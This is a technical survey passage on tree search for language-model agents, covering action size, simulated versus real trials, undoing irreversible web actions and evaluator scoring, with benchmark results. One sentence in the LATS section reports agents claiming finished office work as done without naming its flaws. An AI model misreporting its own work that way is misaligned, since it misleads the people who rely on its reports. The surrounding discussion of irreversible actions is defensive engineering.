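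With 600 seconds of search per episode, both versions succeeded 87.4% of the time, about 27 percentage points more than the policy without search. With 1,800 seconds, the version with values reached 91.6% and the one without reached 88.4%, a small gap for 500 episodes per version. Ren and colleagues explain that the values become useful only once the search goes deeper, because branches near the root are all still far from the goal and get similar predictions. Even without value estimates, search with a good prior achieved most of the improvement over the policy without search.

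### How large an action should be

The designer also decides how much text counts as one action. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that smaller actions allow more precise guidance but increase branching and computation. The table gives rough figures for reasoning steps (from Wei and colleagues), game commands (from Shi and colleagues), and web actions (from Koh and colleagues).

| One action is | Children per node | Depth of the tree | Cost of a child |
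|---|---|---|---|
| a token | up to the whole vocabulary, often over 100,000 | hundreds for a short program | one step of the model |
| a reasoning step | a few samples | 8 to 20 in mathematics | a sentence or more, plus scoring |
| a game command | about 16 valid commands in *Zork1* | 10 to 30 per search | a fast reply from the game |
| a web action | 5 | at most 5 | four sampled responses and a page load |
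| a whole program | no fixed limit | the number of successive revisions | a full program and the time to run it |

A single-token action takes little compute to generate, but a search with a budget of 30 simulations would hardly get past the first few words, and half a line of code is hard to evaluate. Generating a whole program as one action takes far more compute, but a test suite can score every node, so no rollout is needed. But this feedback covers the program as a whole, so the search cannot keep a correct first half and branch from there. It has to rely on the model to preserve that half when rewriting the program.

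Web actions lie in between, and running the environment takes most of the computation. Koh and colleagues capped both search depth and the number of executed actions at five to save computation. They acknowledge that this put some tasks out of reach, since people usually need ten or more actions for the hardest ones.

### Adding a new child or deepening an old one

Most systems fix the number of children in advance. This makes little sense when an action is a whole answer, because the model can always write another one, and the next may be the best so far. Progressive widening, an older technique from Go, lets a node have more children as its visits accumulate. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces AB-MCTS, for adaptive branching, which instead uses the scores obtained so far to decide whether to add a child.

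Each node in AB-MCTS holds a complete answer and its score, which is between 0 and 1 in the main setup. Every node also has a child called GEN, which stands for "generate another answer from here". At the root, this produces a fresh attempt. At any other node, it produces a revision of that node's answer, and the model is given the earlier attempts on that path and the feedback on them. If the search selects GEN, it adds one child to the node. If it selects an existing child, it moves down to that child and chooses again in the same way.

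GEN has no answers below it, so UCT cannot give it a value. AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling instead. For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the score that the option would produce. It draws one random number from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with a high average often wins, but an option with little data sometimes wins too because its distribution is wide, which serves the same purpose as UCT's exploration bonus.

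One version, AB-MCTS-A, first chooses between GEN and CONT, which stands for continuing from any existing child. In its simplest form, it gives each option a beta distribution, draws a value from each, and chooses the option with the higher draw. Both parameters of each distribution start at 0.5, and each score r adds r to the first and 1 − r to the second. Suppose a node's direct children scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and two revisions further down scored 0.9 and 0.7. The children's scores give GEN parameters of 1.5 and 2.5, with a mean of 0.375, and the revisions' scores give CONT 2.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.7. GEN's draw is higher about one time in six. Otherwise, AB-MCTS-A chooses CONT and uses a second round of draws to pick one of the three children.

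The other version, AB-MCTS-M, keeps the children separate and models each score as the quality of the child's original answer plus noise from revision. It estimates how much quality varies between children and uses this to predict the quality of a new one. A new answer is unlikely to be much better than the original answers if they were all similar in quality, but it has a fair chance of beating them all if they varied widely. In that case, the search chooses GEN more often.

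Misaki and colleagues tested both versions on competitive programming problems. The search used the results of each problem's public tests, and a solution counted only if it passed the hidden ones. They compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling, which makes independent attempts and keeps the best, and with a standard UCT search that adds five children per expansion. With GPT-4o, every version of AB-MCTS beat both alternatives for most budgets up to 128 model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS moved ahead between 64 and 512.

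A fixed width of five is a weak baseline at these budgets. With 128 calls, the standard search can expand only about 25 nodes, and it must generate five revisions of each, even if the first makes the solution worse. A version that added one child at a time might have done better. On three machine-learning competitions, Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS only with repeated sampling. AB-MCTS-A did better in all three, while AB-MCTS-M did slightly worse in one. The advantage of AB-MCTS therefore seems real but depends on a fairly large budget and a reliable score.

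### Searching over scientific programs

Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) also has to choose between widening and deepening, but it uses a PUCT-style rule. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues built it for scientific problems where a program's output has a measurable score, such as forecast error (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025). In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced that the work had been published in *Nature* and that a prototype built with it was open to selected testers.

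Every node is a complete program. At each iteration, ERA picks one program from anywhere in the tree, asks the language model to improve it, runs the new version and adds it as a child. Picking an old program again widens the tree there, and picking the newest one deepens it. The rule selects the program with the highest value of:

rank score + c · (1 / |T|) · √(ΣV) / (1 + V)

Here |T| is the number of programs in the tree, V is the program's visit count and ΣV is the sum of all visit counts. The model cannot list a program's possible revisions in advance, so there is no set of children to assign priors to. Instead, every existing program gets the same prior, 1/|T|. The rank score depends on the program's position among all those found so far. Using ranks allows the same value of c, here 1, to work for tasks with very different scoring scales.

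Suppose the tree has 100 programs with nine ancestors each on average, so the visit counts add up to 1,000. A new program with one visit has a bonus of 0.16, and one with 20 visits has a bonus of 0.015. If ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, the new program can rank about 14 places below the one with 20 visits and still be chosen first.

The backup raises the visit counts of all the new program's ancestors but does not average its score into theirs. A program whose revisions keep failing therefore loses its bonus but keeps its score. ERA accumulates only visit counts, one of the two statistics that define Monte Carlo tree search, and Aygün and colleagues consider it closer to a bandit over a flat list of nodes.

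The prompt had a large effect on what entered the tree. One task was to combine data on individual cells from different laboratories while removing the differences the laboratories had introduced. Without guidance, ERA arrived at a method similar to an existing one, ComBat, and improved on it. Aygün and colleagues then gave it summaries of nine published methods, and its versions of eight of them beat the originals. The best version came from a change at attempt 429, when the program began to correct the data with ComBat before applying the assigned method. They also asked for hybrids of 55 pairs of methods, and 24 of the hybrids beat both methods they combined. In total, 40 of 87 searches produced a program that outperformed every published method on the public leaderboard.

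To check whether the tree itself helped, Aygün and colleagues compared the best result from 128 search nodes in ERA with the best of 1,000 independent attempts. They tested five language models on the cell task and a flu forecasting task, taking the best of three runs. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced the forecasting error from 92.39 to 72.70. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error fell only from 85.03 to 84.56, which is within the usual variation between runs. GPT-5 did slightly better on the cell task with independent attempts, at 0.6740 against 0.6671. The researchers comment that GPT-5's first attempts were already so good that the difference didn't matter, and they expect the same on more tasks as models improve.

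### Learning from failures during the search

In the systems described so far, the policy model receives feedback only from the current path. MC-DML also uses failures on other paths. When a simulation ends in the player's death, GPT-3.5 writes one sentence of advice based on the record of the game. In later simulations from the same root, the prompt that produces the prior includes up to three of these sentences, along with the previous observation, the last command and the current observation.

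For example, at one point in the game *Zork1*, the player can open a trapdoor, which earns points immediately but leads to death in the dark, or take a lantern, which earns nothing at first. Without advice, the trapdoor ended the search with a mean value of 13.02 and the lantern with 12.66, so the agent opened the trapdoor. With advice such as "Ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas", the lantern had the highest prior, 0.22. It received 252 of the 350 simulations and finished with a mean value of 14.26, compared with 4.41 for the trapdoor.

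Shi and colleagues tested MC-DML on nine games. It matched or beat two earlier methods, which alternated tree search with training, in every game except *Ludicorp*. In *Zork1*, MC-DML scored 48.7 points on average, while the earlier methods reached 38.2 and 45.2 after four rounds. GPT-3.5 choosing commands without a search scored 0. In *Deephome*, MC-DML scored 67 and the better of the earlier methods scored 35. Scores in the hardest games are still low, since the maximum is 350 in *Zork1* and 300 in *Deephome*.

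Removing the advice lowered the score from 48.7 to 38.3 in *Zork1*, but only from 67 to 62.7 in *Deephome*. In *Ztuu*, where the full method scored 23.7, the advice added 3 points, and a separate feature that searches deeper when it finds no reward added about 16. Each of these figures is an average of only three runs. Advice seems to help most when a tempting action is fatal for a reason that can be stated in one sentence.

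MC-DML can only reorder actions, because the game supplies the full list of valid commands. On the web, changing the prompt can also add actions that the model would not otherwise have proposed. *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt to carry lessons from one task to the next. After a task, the program finds the actions whose value in the search differed most from the model's predicted chance of success. The model then compares what it expected each of these actions to do with what happened and writes down the lesson. When a later task reaches a similar page, the program retrieves the most relevant lessons and adds them to the prompt.

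### Several models in one tree

Asking one model repeatedly often produces the same action. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) gets variety by having different models propose a node's children. One pool contains three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and another contains GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. When a model's attempt fails, a model from the pool writes a reflection, which is added to every model's later prompts.

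SYMPHONY treats the choice of model as a separate bandit problem. For each proposal, it picks the model with the highest average score plus a bonus of α · √(ln N(total) / (N(model) + 1)), where N counts calls. Zhu and colleagues found that α = 20 worked best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this bonus is much larger than the scores. After 100 calls, a model with 33 calls has a bonus of 7.4, and one more call lowers it by 0.1. The models therefore come close to taking turns. With a small α, the pool of models behaved like a single model and did worse.

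The table gives the success rates in per cent. MBPP consists of short Python programming problems.

| System | HotpotQA | WebShop | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 71 | 38 | 81.1 |
| SYMPHONY with GPT-4 only | 76 | 60 | 91.2 |
| SYMPHONY, three large models | 79 | 72 | 96.5 |
| SYMPHONY, three small models | 59 | 56 | 92.7 |
| – without the rule for choosing models | 51 | 48 | 90.6 |
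| – without shared reflections | 45 | 46 | 87.1 |
| – without confidence-weighted scores | 51 | 49 | 89.2 |

Much of the improvement over LATS appears with GPT-4 alone, so that part cannot come from mixing models. In the small pool, removing the shared reflections reduced performance the most on all three benchmarks. Using two children per node instead of four lowered the small pool's success rate from 59% to 34% on HotpotQA and from 92.7% to 68.4% on MBPP. Adding more children does not always help, however. Zhu and colleagues report that LATS did best with five children when its developers tried three, five and ten.

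Mixing models produced more variety. On MBPP, one small model gave four different children in under 20% of expansions, while the three models together did so in over 80%. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.2, at which a single model is bound to repeat itself, whereas Koh and colleagues sampled at 1.0. A single model at a higher temperature might close part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 2 had little effect, but they tested this with the three-model pool, which was already varied. They also found that telling the models not to repeat earlier answers made results worse.

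Variety also helps in the HotpotQA test because the environment returns immediate feedback on whether an answer is correct, so each different guess is another chance to succeed. This would not be true for an agent that had to judge its own answers.

Comparing GPT-4 alone with the three large models does not isolate the effect of variety either, since the added models may be better at some of the tasks. A fairer test added the much weaker Mistral and Llama models to GPT-4 on WebShop. The average score rose from 0.80 to 0.83, a statistically significant difference, and the success rate rose from 60% to 62%. Variety appears to help even when the added models are weaker, but by much less than the main results suggest.

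## Where the simulated outcomes come from: imagined and real trials

After the policy model proposes an action, a world model can predict the next state, or the agent can carry out the action in the real environment and observe the response. The search can also score the new node directly, without a rollout.

| Source of the outcome | Example | What a trial takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
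| a world model's prediction | RAP | more generated text | the predicted state can be wrong |
| the real environment | LATS in WebShop | a response from the site at every step | the search has to undo the trial afterwards |
| a score, with no rollout | LATS on programming tasks | one evaluation | the score has to stand in for everything that would follow |

A search can act in the real environment without using rollouts. On programming tasks, LATS runs each program against tests and needs no rollout because the program is already complete. Koh and colleagues' web agent clicks, then scores the page it reaches.

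### RAP: one model in three roles

RAP relies entirely on imagined outcomes. In the 2023 experiments by Hao and colleagues, the language model LLaMA-33B chose moves, predicted their effects and supplied part of the reward. The best-known test was Blocksworld, with at most five blocks per problem. Text describes the current layout, and each move picks up, puts down, stacks or unstacks a block.

1. A program reads the current layout and lists the moves that the rules allow.
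2. The model assigns a probability to each move, given the layout and four solved examples.
3. For the selected move, the model writes down what changes. The program adds the new conditions to the layout and deletes those that no longer hold.
4. The program counts how many of the goal's conditions the new layout meets. It combines this count with the log probability of the move to give the reward.

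A rollout repeats these steps, always taking the move with the highest reward, until the layout meets the goal or the search reaches its depth limit. The model is given only the current layout, not the moves that led to it, so the last steps of a long problem look like a new, short problem.

In one problem, the goal required the orange block to be on the red one, but another condition had to be met first. When LLaMA wrote the plan all at once, it put orange on red immediately and could no longer meet the other condition. RAP made the same mistake in its first iterations, then tried other moves and found a working plan.

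The table gives the share of problems solved, by the minimum number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves (30 problems) | 4 moves (57) | 6 moves (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten plans, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

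With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all the problems and GPT-4 about 48%, so a weak model with search beat a much stronger one without it. But the lead comes from the shorter problems, and on six-move problems the difference is only about two out of 114. RAP also received a list of legal moves at every step, which the models that wrote whole plans did not, so some of its advantage comes from having the rules built in.

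With the larger Llama-2 70B model and 10 iterations, RAP solved 51% of a fuller set of problems, compared with 5% for written plans. Its success rate fell from 74% on six-move problems to 48% at eight moves, 17% at ten and 9% at twelve.

### How errors in predicted states spread

In RAP, a wrong prediction can do more harm than a bad move, because the list of legal moves and the count of goal conditions both depend on the predicted layout. Suppose the search lifts the orange block off the blue one, and the model's prediction omits that the blue block is now free. The program then leaves "pick up blue" off the list of legal moves, and the correct plan disappears from that part of the tree. If the model instead predicts that a covered block is free, the search can plan impossible moves.

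The worst case is a false layout that appears to meet the whole goal. RAP gives it the very large reward for success and backs that reward up to the root, and its usual rule for choosing the final path then selects this one. No one discovers the mistake until the plan is carried out.

These errors accumulate as paths get longer. If the model predicts each layout correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every layout right on 74% of six-move paths and 54% of twelve-move paths. RAP's success rate falls faster than this, but longer problems also have far more possible plans, so prediction errors need not be the main cause. More simulations do not correct a bad prediction, because a node keeps its predicted layout and every later simulation through it starts from the same mistake.

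Planners other than RAP can have this problem too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can exploit its model's errors, giving high values to trajectories that would fail in reality. This is the same selection effect that makes maximum backup risky with a noisy evaluator.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) measured the effect in a strategy game in which several players give orders and compete for supply centres. The agent sampled candidate moves, used a language model to predict the board after each, and chose the move with the best prediction. This helped mainly when the model also received the other players' moves. Without those moves, the predicted gain kept growing as the agent considered more candidates, but the real gain did not.

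Blocksworld is also unusually easy to describe, because a few sentences cover the entire state. A shop's stock levels and discount rules, by contrast, are on a server that the agent cannot inspect. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a realistic state may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt. A fixed prompt can then omit the facts that determine the next response and include many that don't matter.

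Training a language model to predict its environment's responses improves its accuracy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that often makes such predictions in its reasoning before it acts. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. Even at the higher rate, five independent predictions would all be correct only 29% of the time. In these tests the model read the real response after each prediction, so an error did not carry over into the next step as it would in an imagined rollout.

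### LATS: six operations in a real environment

LATS avoids prediction errors by acting in the environment during the search. Zhou and colleagues divide each iteration into six operations.

1. Selection follows the highest UCT values from the root to a leaf.
2. Expansion samples several actions from the model, usually five, and sends each to the environment. The response becomes part of the new node.
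3. Evaluation gives each new node a first value.
4. Simulation plays on to an end state, such as a purchase or a final answer. At each step it samples and evaluates several actions and prefers the one with the highest value.
5. Backpropagation averages the final reward into the values along the path.
6. Reflection follows a failure. The model reads the trajectory and its reward, then writes what went wrong and what to try instead. Later prompts include the failed trajectories and these reflections, both when the model proposes actions and when it scores them.

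The first value in the third operation is:

V = λ · LM + (1 − λ) · SC

LM is a score that the language model writes after assessing the node. SC (self-consistency) is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly from the same state, on the assumption that these are more often correct. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. If λ is 0.5, LM is 0.8, and three of five samples gave the same action, for an SC of 0.6, the node's value is 0.7.

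In LATS, the environment responds before the model scores a node, so the score can reflect what the environment returned, such as a product page showing the wrong price. In Tree of Thoughts, from which LATS borrowed the idea of scoring by prompt, the model can assess only its own text. The self-consistency (SC) term in LATS depends less on the environment and works much like a prior, favouring actions that the policy model already prefers.

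### What LATS achieved, and with what help

Zhou and colleagues compared LATS with ReAct and Reflexion. Reflexion makes repeated attempts and writes a reflection after each failure, but it builds no tree. The table gives success rates as percentages. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Model | ReAct | ReAct, best of k attempts | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
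| HotPotQA | 100 | GPT-3.5 | 32 | 38 | 51 | 63 |
| WebShop | 50 | GPT-3.5 | 28 | 32 | 35 | 38 |
| HumanEval | 164 | GPT-3.5 | 56.9 | – | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | GPT-4 | – | – | 91.0 | 92.7 |

On HotPotQA, LATS could try up to 50 trajectories per question and received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Its 63% score is therefore the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one trajectory. An agent in use doesn't get this feedback and would have to choose among its candidate answers some other way.

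Agents are still poor at noticing their own failures. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) counted 400 finished attempts that had lost points. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation.

Comparing LATS with ReAct's 32% overstates the advantage of LATS, because ReAct made only one attempt. The best of 50 ReAct attempts reached 38%, and the best of 250 reached 42%. LATS still did much better than these repeated attempts, so the tree and the reflections helped it use the feedback well. LATS scored 58% without reflections, 37% without the language model's score, and 42% with depth-first search in place of its usual search. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the effect of the reflections is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report 39% for Tree of Thoughts in one table and 49% in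 another, apparently for the same settings.

How much the real environment contributes is also less clear than the design suggests. A version of LATS that answered from memory, without searching Wikipedia, scored 62%, and the retrieved passages on their own added almost nothing to that. Answering from memory first and searching Wikipedia only after a failure raised the score to 71%, but this again requires knowing that the first answer was wrong.

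In WebShop, LATS made successful purchases for 19 of 50 instructions (38%), three more than the best of 30 ReAct attempts. That difference is too small to rely on. The average reward rose more, from 59.1 to 75.9 out of 100, so LATS often found a closer match without finding a perfect one. LATS could buy up to 30 products per instruction and keep the best because WebShop purchases aren't real.

HumanEval is the fairest of the three benchmarks, because LATS guided its search using only tests the model wrote itself, and the official tests were run at the end. With GPT-3.5, LATS beat Reflexion by almost 16 percentage points. With GPT-4, the lead was under 2 points, or about three problems. GPT-4 alone solved 80.1% of the problems, so there was less room for improvement.

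In a later comparison with SYMPHONY, Zhu, Tang and Yue list LATS with GPT-4 as scoring 71% on HotPotQA, 38% in WebShop and 81.1% on MBPP. But Zhou and colleagues report the same three figures for LATS with GPT-3.5, so much of SYMPHONY's lead may come from the stronger model. Zhu and colleagues also state that LATS did best with five children per node, but on HotPotQA it did better with ten, scoring 65%.

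Later models have long overtaken LLaMA-33B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the RAP and LATS results above are evidence of how much search could add to weak models in 2023. They don't establish how much it adds to current ones.

### Going back to an earlier state

Each time the search switches branches, it has to restore an earlier state. Cutting back the prompt is enough on HotPotQA, but a coding agent changes a real machine. Dong, Du and colleagues point out in *DeltaBox* (2026) that if the agent deletes a file or installs a package, cutting the prompt removes the record of the action but not its effect. Restoring the files isn't enough either, because running processes may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist.

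The simplest remedy is replay, which means starting from a clean copy and repeating every action on the path. Dong and colleagues timed this on recorded tree searches over SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Each restore took about 14.2 seconds. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and rerunning its commands took the rest. A search of 30 iterations needed about 28 restores, which added more than six minutes of waiting.

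Restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and saving one takes around a second. In two such systems, saving and restoring took more than 40% of total running time.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. On average, one step of the search changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current files and writes later edits to a new layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running process and can quickly start a new process from it. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, and DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model. With DeltaBox, undoing trials takes 1–2% of the running time.

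Inside a sandbox, resetting need not limit the search. But a snapshot restores only the machine it was taken from, so it can't recall an email that someone else has already received.

Websites are harder to reset because the agent controls the browser but not the server. On a live site, the agent can only return to the first page and repeat its clicks. If an earlier branch put a product in the basket, the product is still there, and if the search results have changed order, clicking the third one can open a different page. Researchers who host copies of websites can reset the server too. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) returns every application to a fixed starting state before each task, while in older benchmarks such as WebArena, one task's changes can persist into the next.

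### WebOperator and actions that cannot be undone

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the work replay takes and its risks. It distinguishes temporary state, such as an open menu or the scroll position, from persistent state, such as an order stored on the server. Its agent uses best-first search, but a Monte Carlo tree search could backtrack in the same way.

To return to a node, WebOperator opens the nearest checkpoint by its web address and repeats only the clicks and scrolls that follow it, rather than replaying the whole path. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from its parent.

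The program repeats the earlier actions in a parallel browser tab. Before each one, it compares the page with the copy it saved on the first visit. If the two don't match, it stops repeating the actions and leaves the main tab where it was. If every page matches, the search continues from the restored state.

The parallel tab protects the agent's place in the search, but both tabs connect to the same server, so clicking "Place order" again in either of them would create a second order. WebOperator therefore has to recognise such actions, and it checks for them twice.

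- Before an action, it flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially irreversible, unless the button has a harmless label such as "back" or "search". It treats links as safe.
- After an action, it looks at what the browser sent to the server. GET requests normally fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it.

When the second check confirms a change, the program discards all earlier nodes and makes the current page the new root. Later replays start after the change and should contain only reversible steps. The search also puts off risky actions while safe ones remain promising, and keeps at most one irreversible action in its queue.

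Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed persistent data. A false alarm merely delays a harmless click. Missing an action is more serious, because the second check runs only after the action has been taken. For example, a link that cancelled a subscription would pass the first check. On sites whose pages change constantly, the saved copies may never match, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the search then becomes a single sequence of actions.

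With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. WebPilot, which uses Monte Carlo tree search with the same model, had completed 37.2%, and Koh and colleagues' agent 19.2%. Dihan and colleagues took these figures from the earlier papers, which count their budgets differently. ScribeAgent had completed 53.0% without tree search.

A test on 155 of the tasks shows more clearly what each part contributed. The percentages below count whole tasks, so each task is worth about 0.65 percentage points.

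| Version, each adding to the one before | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Several varied proposals per step, no tree search | 54.84% | 85 |
| Simple tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
| Checkpoints and handling of irreversible actions | 51.61% | 80 |
| Rule that puts off risky and final actions | 58.71% | 91 |
| Checks in a parallel tab | 60.00% | 93 |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. Almost all the later improvement came from the rule for choosing the next action. Using a parallel tab led to two more completed tasks, which could be chance. The benchmark probably understates the value of these precautions, because an unwanted order on a hosted copy can at most make the agent fail a task, while on a live site somebody has to pay for it.

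Irreversible actions also undermine the statistics that Monte Carlo tree search depends on. UCT estimates an action's value by trying it repeatedly, but an agent can take some actions, such as placing an order, only once. For the actions where a mistake does the most harm, the search has to rely on a prediction or an evaluator's judgement made in advance.

### Looking ahead through recorded pages

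*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) bases such predictions on real observations. Before the main agent receives any tasks, other agents explore the website and record what each action led to. A language model summarises the differences between successive pages, such as which new buttons appeared. When the main agent later considers an action, it looks up the recorded result instead of having a model imagine it. It can look several steps ahead this way without acting on the site.

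The agent discounts plans that depend on uncertain records by multiplying a plan's value by (1 − U) for each step, where U is the uncertainty of that step's outcome. A plan with a value of 0.8 and step uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a discounted value of 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.7 ≈ 0.45. A shorter plan with a value of 0.6 and a single uncertainty of 0.1 would rank higher, with a discounted value of 0.54.

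WebATLAS completed 63.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 WebArena tasks. Its base agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 47.9%. Adding recorded pages as raw code lowered the score to 44.8%, while adding them as summaries raised it to 57.4%. The base agent with a planner but no recorded pages scored 50.9%. The full system combines the summaries and the planner with look-ahead. Cheng and colleagues did not test look-ahead on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from it.

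The method also moves the risk to an earlier stage without removing it, because the exploring agents have to press real buttons. This is harmless on a benchmark copy but not in someone's shop account. The agent receives only a generic placeholder for anything they have not explored.

### Where web agents stand now

Current systems score well above WebOperator's 54.6%. On the original WebArena, Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists three systems between 71.2% and 74.3%. Newer results mostly use a revised version, so they are not directly comparable with WebOperator's score. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and repaired the scoring for this version. On it, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9% for its own largest model, 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even its 9-billion-parameter model reaches 67.2%.

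Desktop scores have risen as well. Agent Alpha scored 64.27% on OSWorld, while the largest NorthCUA model scored 88.6% on OSWorld-Verified. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the best models score 98% on 52 tasks in browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

Agents still fail many tasks on harder benchmarks. On WebArena-Pro, which has 300 tasks across 20 applications, Kerboua and colleagues report that agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best result, 62.3%. The largest NorthCUA model completes 76.3% of the WebArena-Verified tasks that involve one site, but only 17 of the 48 that involve several. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are longer and have interdependent steps, Claude Fable 5.1 fully completes 41.7%.

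## The evaluator model: how trials are scored and what its errors do

When the environment provides no way to confirm success, the search uses an evaluator model's scores as returns. The evaluator may be the policy model with a different prompt or a separate network trained to score trials.

### Prompting a language model for a score

The evaluator for the web agent in EXACT is a prompted GPT-4o, which reads the task and the trajectory so far and picks a verdict from a list. Yu and colleagues sample this answer 20 times, convert each verdict to a number and take the mean. For example, if "success" counts as 1, "on the right track" as 0.5 and "failure" as 0, then 4, 10 and 6 of these verdicts, respectively, give a score of 0.45. The standard error of this score is about 0.08, compared with 0.35 for a single answer.

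A method that takes less compute reads a graded score from the model's probabilities for a single token. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, ask a model whether a program is correct and use the probability that its next token is "Yes". For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could see only the five most likely tokens. If "Yes" was not among them but "No" was, with probability p, they used 1 − p. One drawback of this method is that the model has to answer before it can write out any reasoning. Some prompts ask for a reason after the verdict, but Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, points out that this cannot improve the verdict, because a model writes from left to right.

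The search can also score an action by how often the policy model proposes it, which needs no scoring prompt. An action proposed in 12 of 20 samples scores 0.6. This is the self-consistency term in LATS, and it takes little extra work when the search has already drawn the samples. The program must recognise when two wordings mean the same thing, and Li describes ToolChain*, a system that trains a separate model to do this. A mistake that the policy model proposes often will score as high as a correct answer it proposes equally often.

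Scores from different models are hard to compare, because one model may routinely give 0.9 where another gives 0.6. This is a problem for systems such as SYMPHONY, in which several models propose actions for the same tree. *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from the computation that produced the action, instead of asking a model for one. Each layer of a language model adds a change to its internal representation of the text. GLIDE gives a higher score when these changes point in the same direction as their total and when the model assigned high probabilities to its tokens. It then ranks the score against the same model's last 50 scores and uses the harmonic mean of score and rank as the reward. An action with a score of 0.4 that ranks above 90% of its model's recent actions gets a reward of 0.55.

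With the same three small models and search budget as SYMPHONY, GLIDE raised the success rate from 59% to 73% on HotpotQA and from 43% to 54% on the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers. On WebShop it made almost no difference (57% against 56%). GLIDE also varies the number of children per node, so the new score may not account for all of the improvement. Because the score measures something close to confidence, it probably can't detect errors that the model makes confidently.

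### Training a network to predict success

A language-model search can train its evaluator on the results of finished solutions, much as AlphaGo's value network learned from finished games. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) first had the policy model solve training problems with known answers. They rewarded each solution for its final answer and gave every step a target value. In the simplest version, the target is the final reward. Another version, TD-λ, blends that reward with the value network's predictions for later steps. The network is then trained to predict the targets by minimising the squared error.

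If three out of ten attempts that pass through a partial solution end correctly, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.3. The network therefore learns to predict the probability that the policy model will succeed from a given point, even though no one has labelled the individual steps. Feng and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which scores only finished answers.

The comparison of evaluators used a simple search that follows the highest-scoring step and changed only the source of the scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

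| Task | Policy model | Prompted LLaMA | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | 37.4 | 45.8 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | – | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Game of 24 | fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | 9.2 | 21.0 | 64.8 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-3.5 | – | 15.5 | 19.1 |

The trained network, based on LLaMA2-7B, was a better evaluator than the much stronger GPT-3.5 in every comparison. Its lead was far smaller when GPT-3.5 also proposed the steps, as one would expect, because the network had learned how often LLaMA succeeds from a given point and had not been trained on GPT-3.5's steps. Cutting the training data to a third lowered the accuracy of the AlphaZero-like search on GSM8K from 52.7% to 49.7%.

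### Scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It is trained on solutions in which people or programs have labelled the steps, usually up to the first mistake. *CMCTS* (2025) describes how a tree search can turn the PRM's output into a value. The PRM produces one raw number for the label "positive" and one for "negative", and the softmax function converts them into the probability of "positive", which is the value. If the raw numbers are 2 and 0, the value is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

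A step can be correct without being useful. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, observe that a model can restate the problem or list its constraints without making progress. A process reward model (PRM) still gives such steps high scores. Multiplying step scores also penalizes longer solutions, even correct ones. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, while four give 0.81.

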